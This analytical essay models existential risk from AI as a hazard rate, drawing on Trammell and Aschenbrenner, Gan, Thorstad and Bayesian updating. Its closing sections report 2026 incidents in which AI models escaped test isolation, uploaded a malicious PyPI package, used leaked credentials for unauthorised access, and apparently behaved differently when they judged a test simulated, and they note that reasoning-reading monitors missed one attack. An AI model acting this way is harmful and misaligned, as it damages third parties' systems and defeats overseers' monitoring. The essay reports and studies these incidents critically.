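Even without ever-better safeguards, the total hazard could be finite if the danger ended. Whether it can end depends on the kind of risk. State risk builds up for as long as a dangerous condition lasts. An AI system in use creates this kind of risk, because every month gives it new opportunities to act against its developers. Transition risk comes from each step to a new technology, however long the step takes. An example is training a stronger system whose properties nobody yet knows.

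Stopping all technological progress would end transition risk but leave the existing state risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner point out that catastrophe would then eventually be certain if the state risk never fell. Further progress can lower the state risk, but each step adds transition risk.

Suppose every step has at least a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, and every level of technology has its own constant state risk. Catastrophe is then certain eventually, whether people keep taking steps forever or stop at some level. Long-run survival requires steps that become safer quickly enough, or a level at which people can stop and keep reducing the state risk.

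The effect of speed also depends on the kind of risk. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation, where all the risk is state risk, a sudden leap that skips the ten years after year 75 raises the chance of surviving forever from about 65% to 65.7%. For transition risk, they make the hazard at any moment proportional to the speed of progress raised to a power ζ. Doubling the speed halves the time each stretch of progress takes, so it multiplies the total hazard of that stretch by 2^(ζ−1). Faster progress therefore raises the total hazard if ζ is above 1 and leaves it unchanged if ζ is 1.

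A planner who responds to faster progress with stricter safety rules can change this. Under the simulation's values, and with safety measures already in place, a brief acceleration lowers total risk as long as ζ is below 5. Trammell and Aschenbrenner warn that this result relies on measures that protect against several experiments at once. Monitoring wastewater for new diseases does this, but safety equipment that every laboratory must buy does not.

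The 2024 draft asks whether speeding up technology lowers total risk, while a later version, *Existential Risk and Growth* (2025), asks which growth rate minimises it. The later version concludes that this rate is typically positive and may easily be high, and that below it, faster growth both raises consumption and lowers total risk. According to passages quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), the risk-minimising rate can be finite if transition risk rises more than proportionally with speed, but it stays above zero as long as there is any state risk.

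2PM, a business publication, goes too far when it treats this as a general argument against slowing down and writes that risk "is outrun". The best rate of progress can be positive and still be well below the present rate, and progress lowers the total risk only if it leads to a safer state.

### The pacing models

Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, has modelled a dangerous period with a definite end. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, studies a "takeoff" that starts when AI fully automates software engineering and ends when AI dominates top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The catastrophe is an irreversible loss of human control. At any moment the monthly hazard is

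(state risk + transition risk per unit of progress × speed of progress) × e^(−safety knowledge).

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that at full speed the takeoff would last 18 months and have a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe. The survival probability is e^(−H), where H is the cumulative hazard, so a 25% chance of survival gives an H of ln 4, or about 1.386. Gan notes that others give much lower probabilities of catastrophe, including medians of 5% to 10% in surveys of AI researchers. A 5% probability corresponds to a cumulative hazard of about 0.05.

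Half of the hazard in Gan's scenario is state risk and half is transition risk. If developers went half as fast and safety research made no progress, the state risk would double to 1.386 and the transition risk would stay at 0.693. The chance of survival would fall from 25% to 12.5%, so slowing down helps only if people use the extra time to make AI safer.

Safety research can make a large difference in the model. The AI Futures Project judges that the probability of catastrophe would fall to about 40% if outside assessors estimated each company's risk and the government capped it. Gan also assumes that this regime would work like a year's pause at the start, during which safety research continues. He calculates that to reach 40%, each month of research at the usual level must remove 8.3% of all later hazard.

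He then considers a laboratory that does only safety research for a year before it resumes development. Computing power keeps growing during that year, so the laboratory can later repeat the full-speed path with a smaller share of its computers and use the rest for safety. This reduces the probability of catastrophe to 8% even if safety research is only 69% as productive as assumed.

In a companion paper, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), Gan considers moving computing power from customers to safety research without delaying development. This shift cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% under a lower starting estimate. In both cases the cumulative hazard falls by nearly half.

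All these figures include hazard only during the takeoff, after which the model sets it to zero. Gan justifies this by suggesting that an AI system that surpasses human experts and is still under control could help make its successors safe. The assumption matters a great deal because the hazard is highest at the end of the takeoff. At full speed, it rises from 0.0047 to 1.20 a month, and three-quarters of the total comes in the last three months.

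Suppose progress stops at the end of the takeoff, which removes the transition risk, but the state risk does not drop to zero and safety research keeps reducing it at the usual rate. After a full-speed takeoff, the state risk starts at 0.60 a month and falls by 8.3% a month. It adds up to about 7 over time, so even those who survive the takeoff have only about a 1 in 1,000 chance of surviving what follows.

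After the year of safety research, the state risk starts at about 0.025 a month and adds up to about 0.41, so the overall chance of survival is about 61% instead of 92%. The total is finite in both cases, but most of the danger comes after the point where Gan stops counting. He also considers variants in which danger continues, and finds that late delays become more worthwhile because the knowledge they add protects everything afterwards.

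### What must hold afterwards

In Gan's scenario, a full-speed takeoff cuts the chance of surviving forever to a quarter of what it would otherwise be. Whether that chance is above zero depends on what happens after the takeoff.

State risk from the AI systems that remain in use must fall towards zero fast enough that its total is finite. Any later generations of AI must either stop coming or become safer fast enough that their transition risks have a finite total. People must also prevent the original danger from returning. Suppose a treaty bans the most dangerous systems but has a 0.1% chance of collapsing each year, and a collapse has a 10% chance of leading to catastrophe before people can restore the treaty. This creates a hazard of about 0.01% a year, and if neither chance ever falls, the hazard never drops below that level.

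Toby Ord calls the goal existential security, a condition in which existential risk is low and stays low. For a future of a million years, a constant risk of one in a billion per year would be good enough, since it leaves a 99.9% chance of survival. Surviving forever requires more, because any constant risk, however low, makes catastrophe almost certain over enough time. The institutions that protect people would have to keep becoming more reliable as they aged.

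Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-In* (2022) that advanced AI could make extremely durable institutions possible. Computers could store an exact description of an institution's goals, using error correction and many copies to preserve it, and AI systems could pursue those goals for millions and perhaps trillions of years. To have a 90% chance of lasting a trillion years, an institution would need an average hazard of about one in ten trillion a year.

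Sandberg and Armstrong's result suggests that redundancy could plausibly reduce the risk of accidental damage to stored information to such low levels. Redundancy does not protect against a mistake in the original goals, since every copy would preserve it. An institution powerful enough to prevent all dangerous AI development forever could also take away people's ability to make meaningful choices, which Cappelen and colleagues count as a failure to survive. The durability needed to make the hazard summable would also make either mistake permanent.

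### Thorstad's doubts about the "time of perils"

The astronomer Carl Sagan and several philosophers have suggested that humanity is living through a "time of perils", a short period of high risk before a much safer future. Thorstad argues in *Existential Risk Pessimism and the Time of Perils* (2022) that we have little reason to expect such a sharp fall in risk. He is mainly concerned with the value of reducing risk today, which depends on how long humanity can expect to survive afterwards.

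A long future is likely only if the risk falls soon and by a factor of thousands. If the risk stays at 20% a century, humanity can expect to survive about four more centuries. If it falls to 1% after twenty centuries, the expected number of further centuries rises only to about five, because humanity has only about a 1% chance of reaching the safer period. If it falls to 0.01% after two centuries, the expected number is about 6,400.

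Thorstad doubts that any of the usual explanations can justify expecting such a large fall in risk so soon. Settling other planets would take a long time and might not protect people from misaligned AI. Humanity may become wiser, but that gives no reason to expect a fall this large or this early. He also criticised Aschenbrenner's early model for making consumption the source of the risk, when the dangers that worry people most come from new technology.

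Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that people have largely asserted the time of perils without a strong defence, and they offer their newer model as that defence. In this model, technology itself raises the hazard, which answers the criticism of the early version. But their reply explains only why the hazard might fall, not why it would fall sharply. In their simulation, the hazard takes about 170 years to halve. At that rate, a thousandfold reduction would take about 1,700 years, much longer than Thorstad's argument allows.

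If superintelligent AI poses a one-time transition risk, the hazard could fall sharply, since most of the danger would end with the transition. The remaining state risk would still have to be very low, and Gan's models assume it is zero. Thorstad's doubts therefore also apply to this explanation, unless there is a separate reason to expect AI systems to be safe once they surpass people.

Ord replies that Bostrom's argument needs only a small chance of a sharp fall, which avoids this problem. A 1% chance of the fall that leads to 6,400 expected centuries would add 64 centuries on average, many more than the four that humanity could otherwise expect. This supports trying to reduce risk now, but if there is only a 1% chance that the hazard ever becomes low enough, the chance of long-run survival is at most 1%.

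## Judging a decline when the hazard is uncertain

Nobody knows the future hazard of advanced AI, so judging whether it falls fast enough means considering several paths it might take. We can calculate the chance of survival on each path and then average the results, weighting each by our credence in that path (how probable we think it is).

If the hazard rate on a path integrates to a total H, the chance of surviving forever on that path is e^(−H), or zero if H is infinite. The long-run survival probability is the average of e^(−H) over all paths, weighted by each path's probability. Paths with infinite H add nothing to this average, and every other path adds at most its own probability. So the long-run survival probability cannot exceed the probability that the true path is summable, meaning that its H is finite.

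Suppose we have 30% credence that the total hazard is 0.2, all of it within the next century, and 70% credence that the hazard rate stays at 0.1% a year forever.

| Time | Chance of surviving until then | Credence in the summable path after surviving |
|---|---|---|
| Now | 100% | 30% |
| 100 years | 87.9% | 27.9% |
| 1,000 years | 50.3% | 48.8% |
| 10,000 years | 24.6% | 99.99% |

The chance of survival is 88% over a century but falls toward about 25% over the long run. Surviving the first century slightly lowers our credence in the summable path, because that path is the more dangerous of the two during that period and its advantage appears only later.

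Averaging the hazards gives the correct chance of long-run survival only if the weights on the paths are updated over time. Each year's hazard is conditional on survival so far, and long survival makes the constant path less likely. A 70% credence in a constant hazard of 0.1% a year falls to 51% by year 1,000, so the averaged hazard is then 0.051%. The averaged hazards add up to about 1.4 over all time, which gives a survival chance of e^(−1.4), the same 25%. If the weight stayed at 70%, the average would stay at 0.07% a year and the calculated chance of long-run survival would be zero.

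Someone who claims that catastrophe is certain must therefore give zero credence to the hazard being summable. The arguments for a permanent floor depend on forecasts of how people will behave and how well safeguards will work, and it is hard to see how anyone could be certain of those. But someone who claims a 90% chance of long-run survival needs at least 90% credence that the hazard is summable, which is also hard to justify.

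### How learning can imitate safety

An estimate of the hazard can fall every year even though nothing has become safer. Suppose that the hazard is the same in every period, but we have no idea what it is and consider every value between 0 and 1 equally likely. If the hazard is q, the chance of surviving n periods is (1 − q)ⁿ. Averaged over all values of q, this is 1/(n + 1). In period n, then, the survival probability drops from 1/n to 1/(n + 1), and the hazard that produces this drop is

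1 − n/(n + 1) = 1/(n + 1).

This is a case of Laplace's rule of succession. The estimated hazard declines harmonically, from 1/2 at first to 1/12 after ten safe periods and 1/102 after a hundred. A chart of these estimates would show the risk falling by 98% in a hundred periods, even though the true hazard, whatever it is, has not changed.

The estimate falls because survival is evidence against high hazards. A reader's comment under *Survivorship curves and existential risk* describes a similar effect in populations, where the hazard can fall because the most vulnerable members die first. If half of a thousand civilisations have a hazard of 10% a year and the other half have a hazard of 0.1%, the average hazard starts at about 5%. After fifty years, about three of the high-hazard civilisations and 476 of the low-hazard ones are left, and the average hazard among them is 0.15%, even though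 no civilisation has become safer.

Laplace's rule starts from a 50% hazard, which few people would accept for a single year. A gamma distribution allows other starting points. It gives each hazard rate λ a weight proportional to

λ^(a−1) × e^(−bλ),

where a and b are positive numbers, and its average is a/b. Surviving t years multiplies each weight by e^(−λt), which simply replaces b with b + t. The estimated hazard rate is then a/(b + t), and the chance of surviving t years is (b/(b + t))^a. So this is another harmonic decline, with an infinite total for every choice of a and b.

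The table compares four beliefs, all with an average hazard rate of 0.1% a year at the start.

| Belief about a constant hazard rate | 100 years | 1,000 years | 10,000 years | A million years | Forever |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known to be 0.1% | 90.5% | 36.8% | 0.005% | about 10⁻⁴³⁴ | 0 |
| Gamma, a = 1, b = 1,000 | 90.9% | 50.0% | 9.1% | 0.1% | 0 |
| Gamma, a = 0.1, b = 100 | 93.3% | 78.7% | 63.0% | 39.8% | 0 |
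| 20% credence in zero, otherwise gamma, a = 1, b = 800 | 91.1% | 55.6% | 25.9% | 20.1% | 20% |

Over a century, the four beliefs give nearly the same chance of survival. Over a million years, the gamma belief with a = 0.1 gives the highest chance, because it puts a lot of weight on extremely low hazards. But its long-run survival probability is still zero, because even an extremely low hazard is eventually fatal if it stays constant.

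Research on patience has found the same effect. Said (2018), in *Hyperbolic discounting*, explains that if a promised reward has a 60% chance of arriving, we should value it at 60% of what it would be worth if it were certain. A survival curve therefore also shows how much to discount delayed rewards. With a known constant hazard, the curve is exponential, but people in experiments discount as if the hazard fell with delay. Sozou (1998), in *On hyperbolic discounting and uncertain hazard rates*, explained this by uncertainty about the hazard, using the gamma case with a = 1. Cavatorta and Groom (2019) extended his theory and showed that people who discount exponentially could appear not to if they doubt that they will be paid.

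The same hazard estimates predict the same chance of survival whether they fall through learning or through better safeguards, but the cause matters a great deal for judging safety work. Laplace's rule lowers the estimate after each year without a catastrophe, even if nobody is working on safety. Someone who took the lower estimate as proof of progress might then accept new risks that the existing safeguards cannot handle.

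### Giving some credence to zero hazard

The last row of the table levels off at 20% because that belief includes a 20% chance that the hazard is exactly zero. This might be true if, for example, superintelligent AI is impossible. Adding such a possibility also changes how the estimate falls. If we give zero hazard 10% credence and spread the other 90% evenly between 0 and 1, as in Laplace's rule, the chance of surviving n periods is 0.1 + 0.9/(n + 1), and the estimated hazard in period n works out as

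9/((n + 1)(n + 9)).

It is 45% in the first period, 4.3% in the tenth and 0.08% in the hundredth. For large n, it is approximately 9/n² in period n, so its sum over all periods is finite.

The chance of lasting forever, as judged at the start, is 10%, exactly the credence we gave to zero hazard. After a hundred safe periods, that credence has risen to 92%, and so has the chance of lasting forever from then on. If we had given zero hazard no credence at the start, the chance of lasting forever would still be zero after the same hundred periods.

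### What a finite record leaves open

Even if we knew the hazard up to now perfectly, we could not tell whether its total over all time is finite. Suppose two hazards both equal 1%/n² in year n for the first hundred years. One keeps falling by this formula, while the other stays forever at the one in a million it reached in year 100. Over the next million years, the falling hazard adds about 0.0001 to the cumulative hazard, while the constant one adds 1. We could not distinguish them using measurements from the first century, and a longer record would not solve the problem, because two hazards could separate after any year we choose.

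In practice we can observe only whether the catastrophe has happened, not the hazard itself. If the hazard is q every year, the chance of ten safe years is (1 − q)¹⁰, which is below 5% only if q is above 26%, so ten safe years rule out only a constant hazard above 26% a year at 95% confidence. Ruling out one above 3% would take a hundred safe years, and ruling out one above 0.1% would take about 3,000.

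If the hazard rate can vary, ten safe years rule out even less. They imply, at the same confidence, that the cumulative hazard over the decade was below about 3, but they don't show whether the hazard was rising or falling.

With so little data, the assumed shape of the path largely determines the estimate. Sepulveda-Jimenez estimated the probability that civilisation suffers an unrecoverable collapse within 1,000 years, using three kinds of model. One assumed a time of perils, one had civilisation move at random between states with competing risks, and one made the hazard depend on AI capabilities and governance. The median estimates ranged from about 1% to about 49%, a wider spread than the uncertainty within each model. Adding experts' forecasts of extinction by 2100 barely changed the initial assumptions. Sepulveda-Jimenez concludes that any single figure mostly reflects the modeller's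 choice of structure.

### What 200,000 years of survival can show

A much longer record can put a useful limit on natural risks. *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) uses this record to rule out constant hazard rates that would make such long survival too improbable compared with a very low rate of one in 100 million a year.

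| Record of survival | Limit on yearly hazard if survival must be at least a tenth as likely | Limit if it need only be a millionth as likely |
|---|---|---|
| 200,000 years, *Homo sapiens* | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 14,000 |
| 315,000 years, with older fossils from Morocco | 1 in 137,000 | 1 in 23,000 |
| 2 million years, the genus *Homo* | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 140,000 |

On the 95% test, 200,000 years exclude a constant hazard above about 1 in 67,000, compared with 26% for ten years.

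The record may be biased, because only a species that survived long enough to develop science could study it. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested this by modelling how long early humans might have needed to become capable of such a study. If that step could happen by chance at any time, the limits on the extinction rate change by less than a factor of two, however unlikely the step is. When the extinction rate is high, the few lineages that develop science tend to do so early, so a long history before science is still evidence of a low rate.

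The limits fail if science always takes nearly 200,000 years to develop, because every observer would then find a long record of survival. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues consider this implausible, partly because signs of modern behaviour such as artwork appeared in parts of Africa more than 100,000 years before they became widespread in Europe. They also find that their limits fit the extinction rates of other mammals and the lifespans of other human species.

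Even this record does not show that natural risk is summable, since a constant hazard of one in a billion a year would fit it easily. If the hazard varied, the record limits only its average. But the result is reassuring for the next century, because even a hazard of 1 in 14,000 a year adds up to only about 0.7%.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues stress that their limits apply only to risks that have stayed the same or declined over human history. If Kennedy's lower estimate of a one in three chance of nuclear war in 1962 was right, and 0.1% of nuclear wars would cause extinction, the extinction risk that year would have been 1 in 3,000, more than four times their most cautious limit. Powerful AI has an even shorter record than nuclear weapons, and the systems change so quickly that a safe year is only weak evidence that the next will be safe.

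### What the AI incidents of 2026 reveal

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. Nine days later, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that the company's Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations during tests. Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in September. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected.

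In the case Anthropic considers most worrying, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for most Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and one of them leaked credentials, which the model used to enter a security company's database. The model repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, despite considerable evidence that it wasn't. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute also reported that Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions in a separate test where the institute had deliberately given it internet access.

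These incidents show that current models can do serious harm to real systems when some safeguards are missing. Anthropic's pre-release tests had not detected misalignment this severe. But Anthropic found no sign that the models pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks, hid what they had done or coordinated with other models. No irreversible catastrophe has occurred yet, so the incidents do not directly measure that hazard.

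The four incidents don't establish a trend either. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed the fourth incident, which had happened in January. A later scan of about 481 million found no others as serious. Plotting the four incidents by disclosure date would make the problem appear to have begun in July. The number of known incidents depends on how thoroughly people search and how much developers publish. The OECD's AI incident monitor even has an entry, *Anthropic Raises AI Misalignment and Cybersecurity Risk in Latest Model Report* (2026), for a company's own risk report.

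Even a complete count of incidents would not show whether the catastrophe hazard is falling, because the hazard also depends on how likely each incident is to cause irreversible harm. In the earlier example, a hundred serious mistakes a year created a hazard of 0.1%. If the number of mistakes halves every year, but each mistake becomes three times as dangerous every year because systems are more capable, then after five years there will be only about three mistakes a year and the hazard will be about 0.76%. The hazard can also fall while reported incidents rise, if developers use the reports to fix weaknesses before a fatal failure.

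Anthropic also compared its models in simulated versions of the incidents. In one test, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. This drop is encouraging, but two data points are consistent with almost any kind of decline. The next generation's rate would be about 11% if the rate keeps shrinking by the same proportion each generation, about 17% if it follows a power law with p of about 1.4, and still about 30% if it has reached a floor.

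It is also unclear how well the test predicts behaviour outside it. The models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that their environment was simulated. In *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Kumari reports a more general worry that models may recognise tests more often than researchers realise and behave differently in them. If so, a falling rate of bad behaviour could partly reflect models getting better at spotting tests.

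### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic also rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, and in February 2026 it rated the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 "very low but not negligible". In July, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 rated the risk from the earlier Claude Fable 5 "very low" and reported no new concerning alignment properties in Opus 5. The blogger Zvi, in *Claude Opus 5*, quotes a qualification that the risk was higher than for models released before Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic raised the rating in its August risk report, and on 1 September it described the risk as "low rather than very low". The rating was still "low" three weeks later in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5.

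Anthropic attributed the worse rating to greater uncertainty after the incident disclosures, so the change is not a measured rise in the hazard between July and September. Some of the behaviour behind the disclosures dated back to January. Learning more can raise or lower an estimate of the hazard without changing the hazard itself. The newer models even did better than Mythos 5 in the simulated incidents while the rating got worse.

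The ratings are also too coarse to add up into a total risk. In June, Anthropic (2026) corrected a summary that had "low" where the full text had "very low". Suppose a developer releases four models a year, each rated "low". The chance of surviving a century is 67% if "low" means a 0.1% chance of catastrophe per model, and 99.6% if it means 0.001%. Either way, a rating that stays the same for every new model gives no reason to think the hazard is summable.

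Outside review provides some support for the ratings. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed the August report for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Zvi says that METR questioned the method but affirmed that the risk is low. However, METR's review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report.

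For a later review, Anthropic gave METR extensive non-public data about a different danger, the automation of AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed in November that catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A correct judgment about the models of one date can still be weak evidence about their successors. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) acknowledges as a limitation that relevant capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow.

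### Evidence that bears on the distant future

We can learn more about the distant future from evidence about why the hazard is falling than from the trend itself. In the example with 30% credence in a summable path, if researchers discovered something four times as likely on that path as on the constant one, our credence in the summable path would rise to 63%, and the long-run survival probability would rise from 25% to 52%. By contrast, surviving the first century lowered that credence by only two percentage points.

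Tests of whether safeguards fail together would be evidence of this kind, since redundancy can keep lowering the hazard only if shared flaws become rarer. Anthropic checked which of its monitors would have caught the incidents. Its new live monitors reliably caught the behaviour, but monitors that read a model's written reasoning after the fact would have missed the attack in the Mythos 5 incident, because they accepted the reasoning's false claim that the environment was simulated. Adding more monitors that read the same reasoning would help little, whereas isolating the test from the internet would have prevented the incident whatever the model wrote.

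It would also help to know what causes dangerous behaviour and whether the remedy will work on more capable systems. Anthropic found no single root cause for the biased reasoning in the Mythos 5 incident, but more alignment training did reduce such reasoning in a test not included in the training. This result is better evidence than a falling incident count because it identifies something developers can repeat. However, Anthropic expects that improving monitoring and reducing reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how its training scores it, will both become harder as models advance. If each generation needs more safety work than the last for the same improvement, the decline in risk could slow or stop.

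The strongest argument for a permanent floor was that developers might use every gain in safety to build more powerful systems, so it also matters what they do when safety is costly. The evidence on this is mixed. Zvi reports that Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic, objected that the company's current safety policy drops earlier commitments to slow down or stop on its own if it could not give enough assurance about the risk. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the change as necessary for flexibility. He added that Anthropic had models of the Mythos class in February but did not make them generally available until June, when it had stronger cybersecurity safeguards, and that this delay was costly. A few months' delay shows that a developer will sometimes give up revenue for safety. But the total hazard would be finite only if developers, or whoever regulates them, accepted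 less and less risk for as long as they run systems that could cause the catastrophe.
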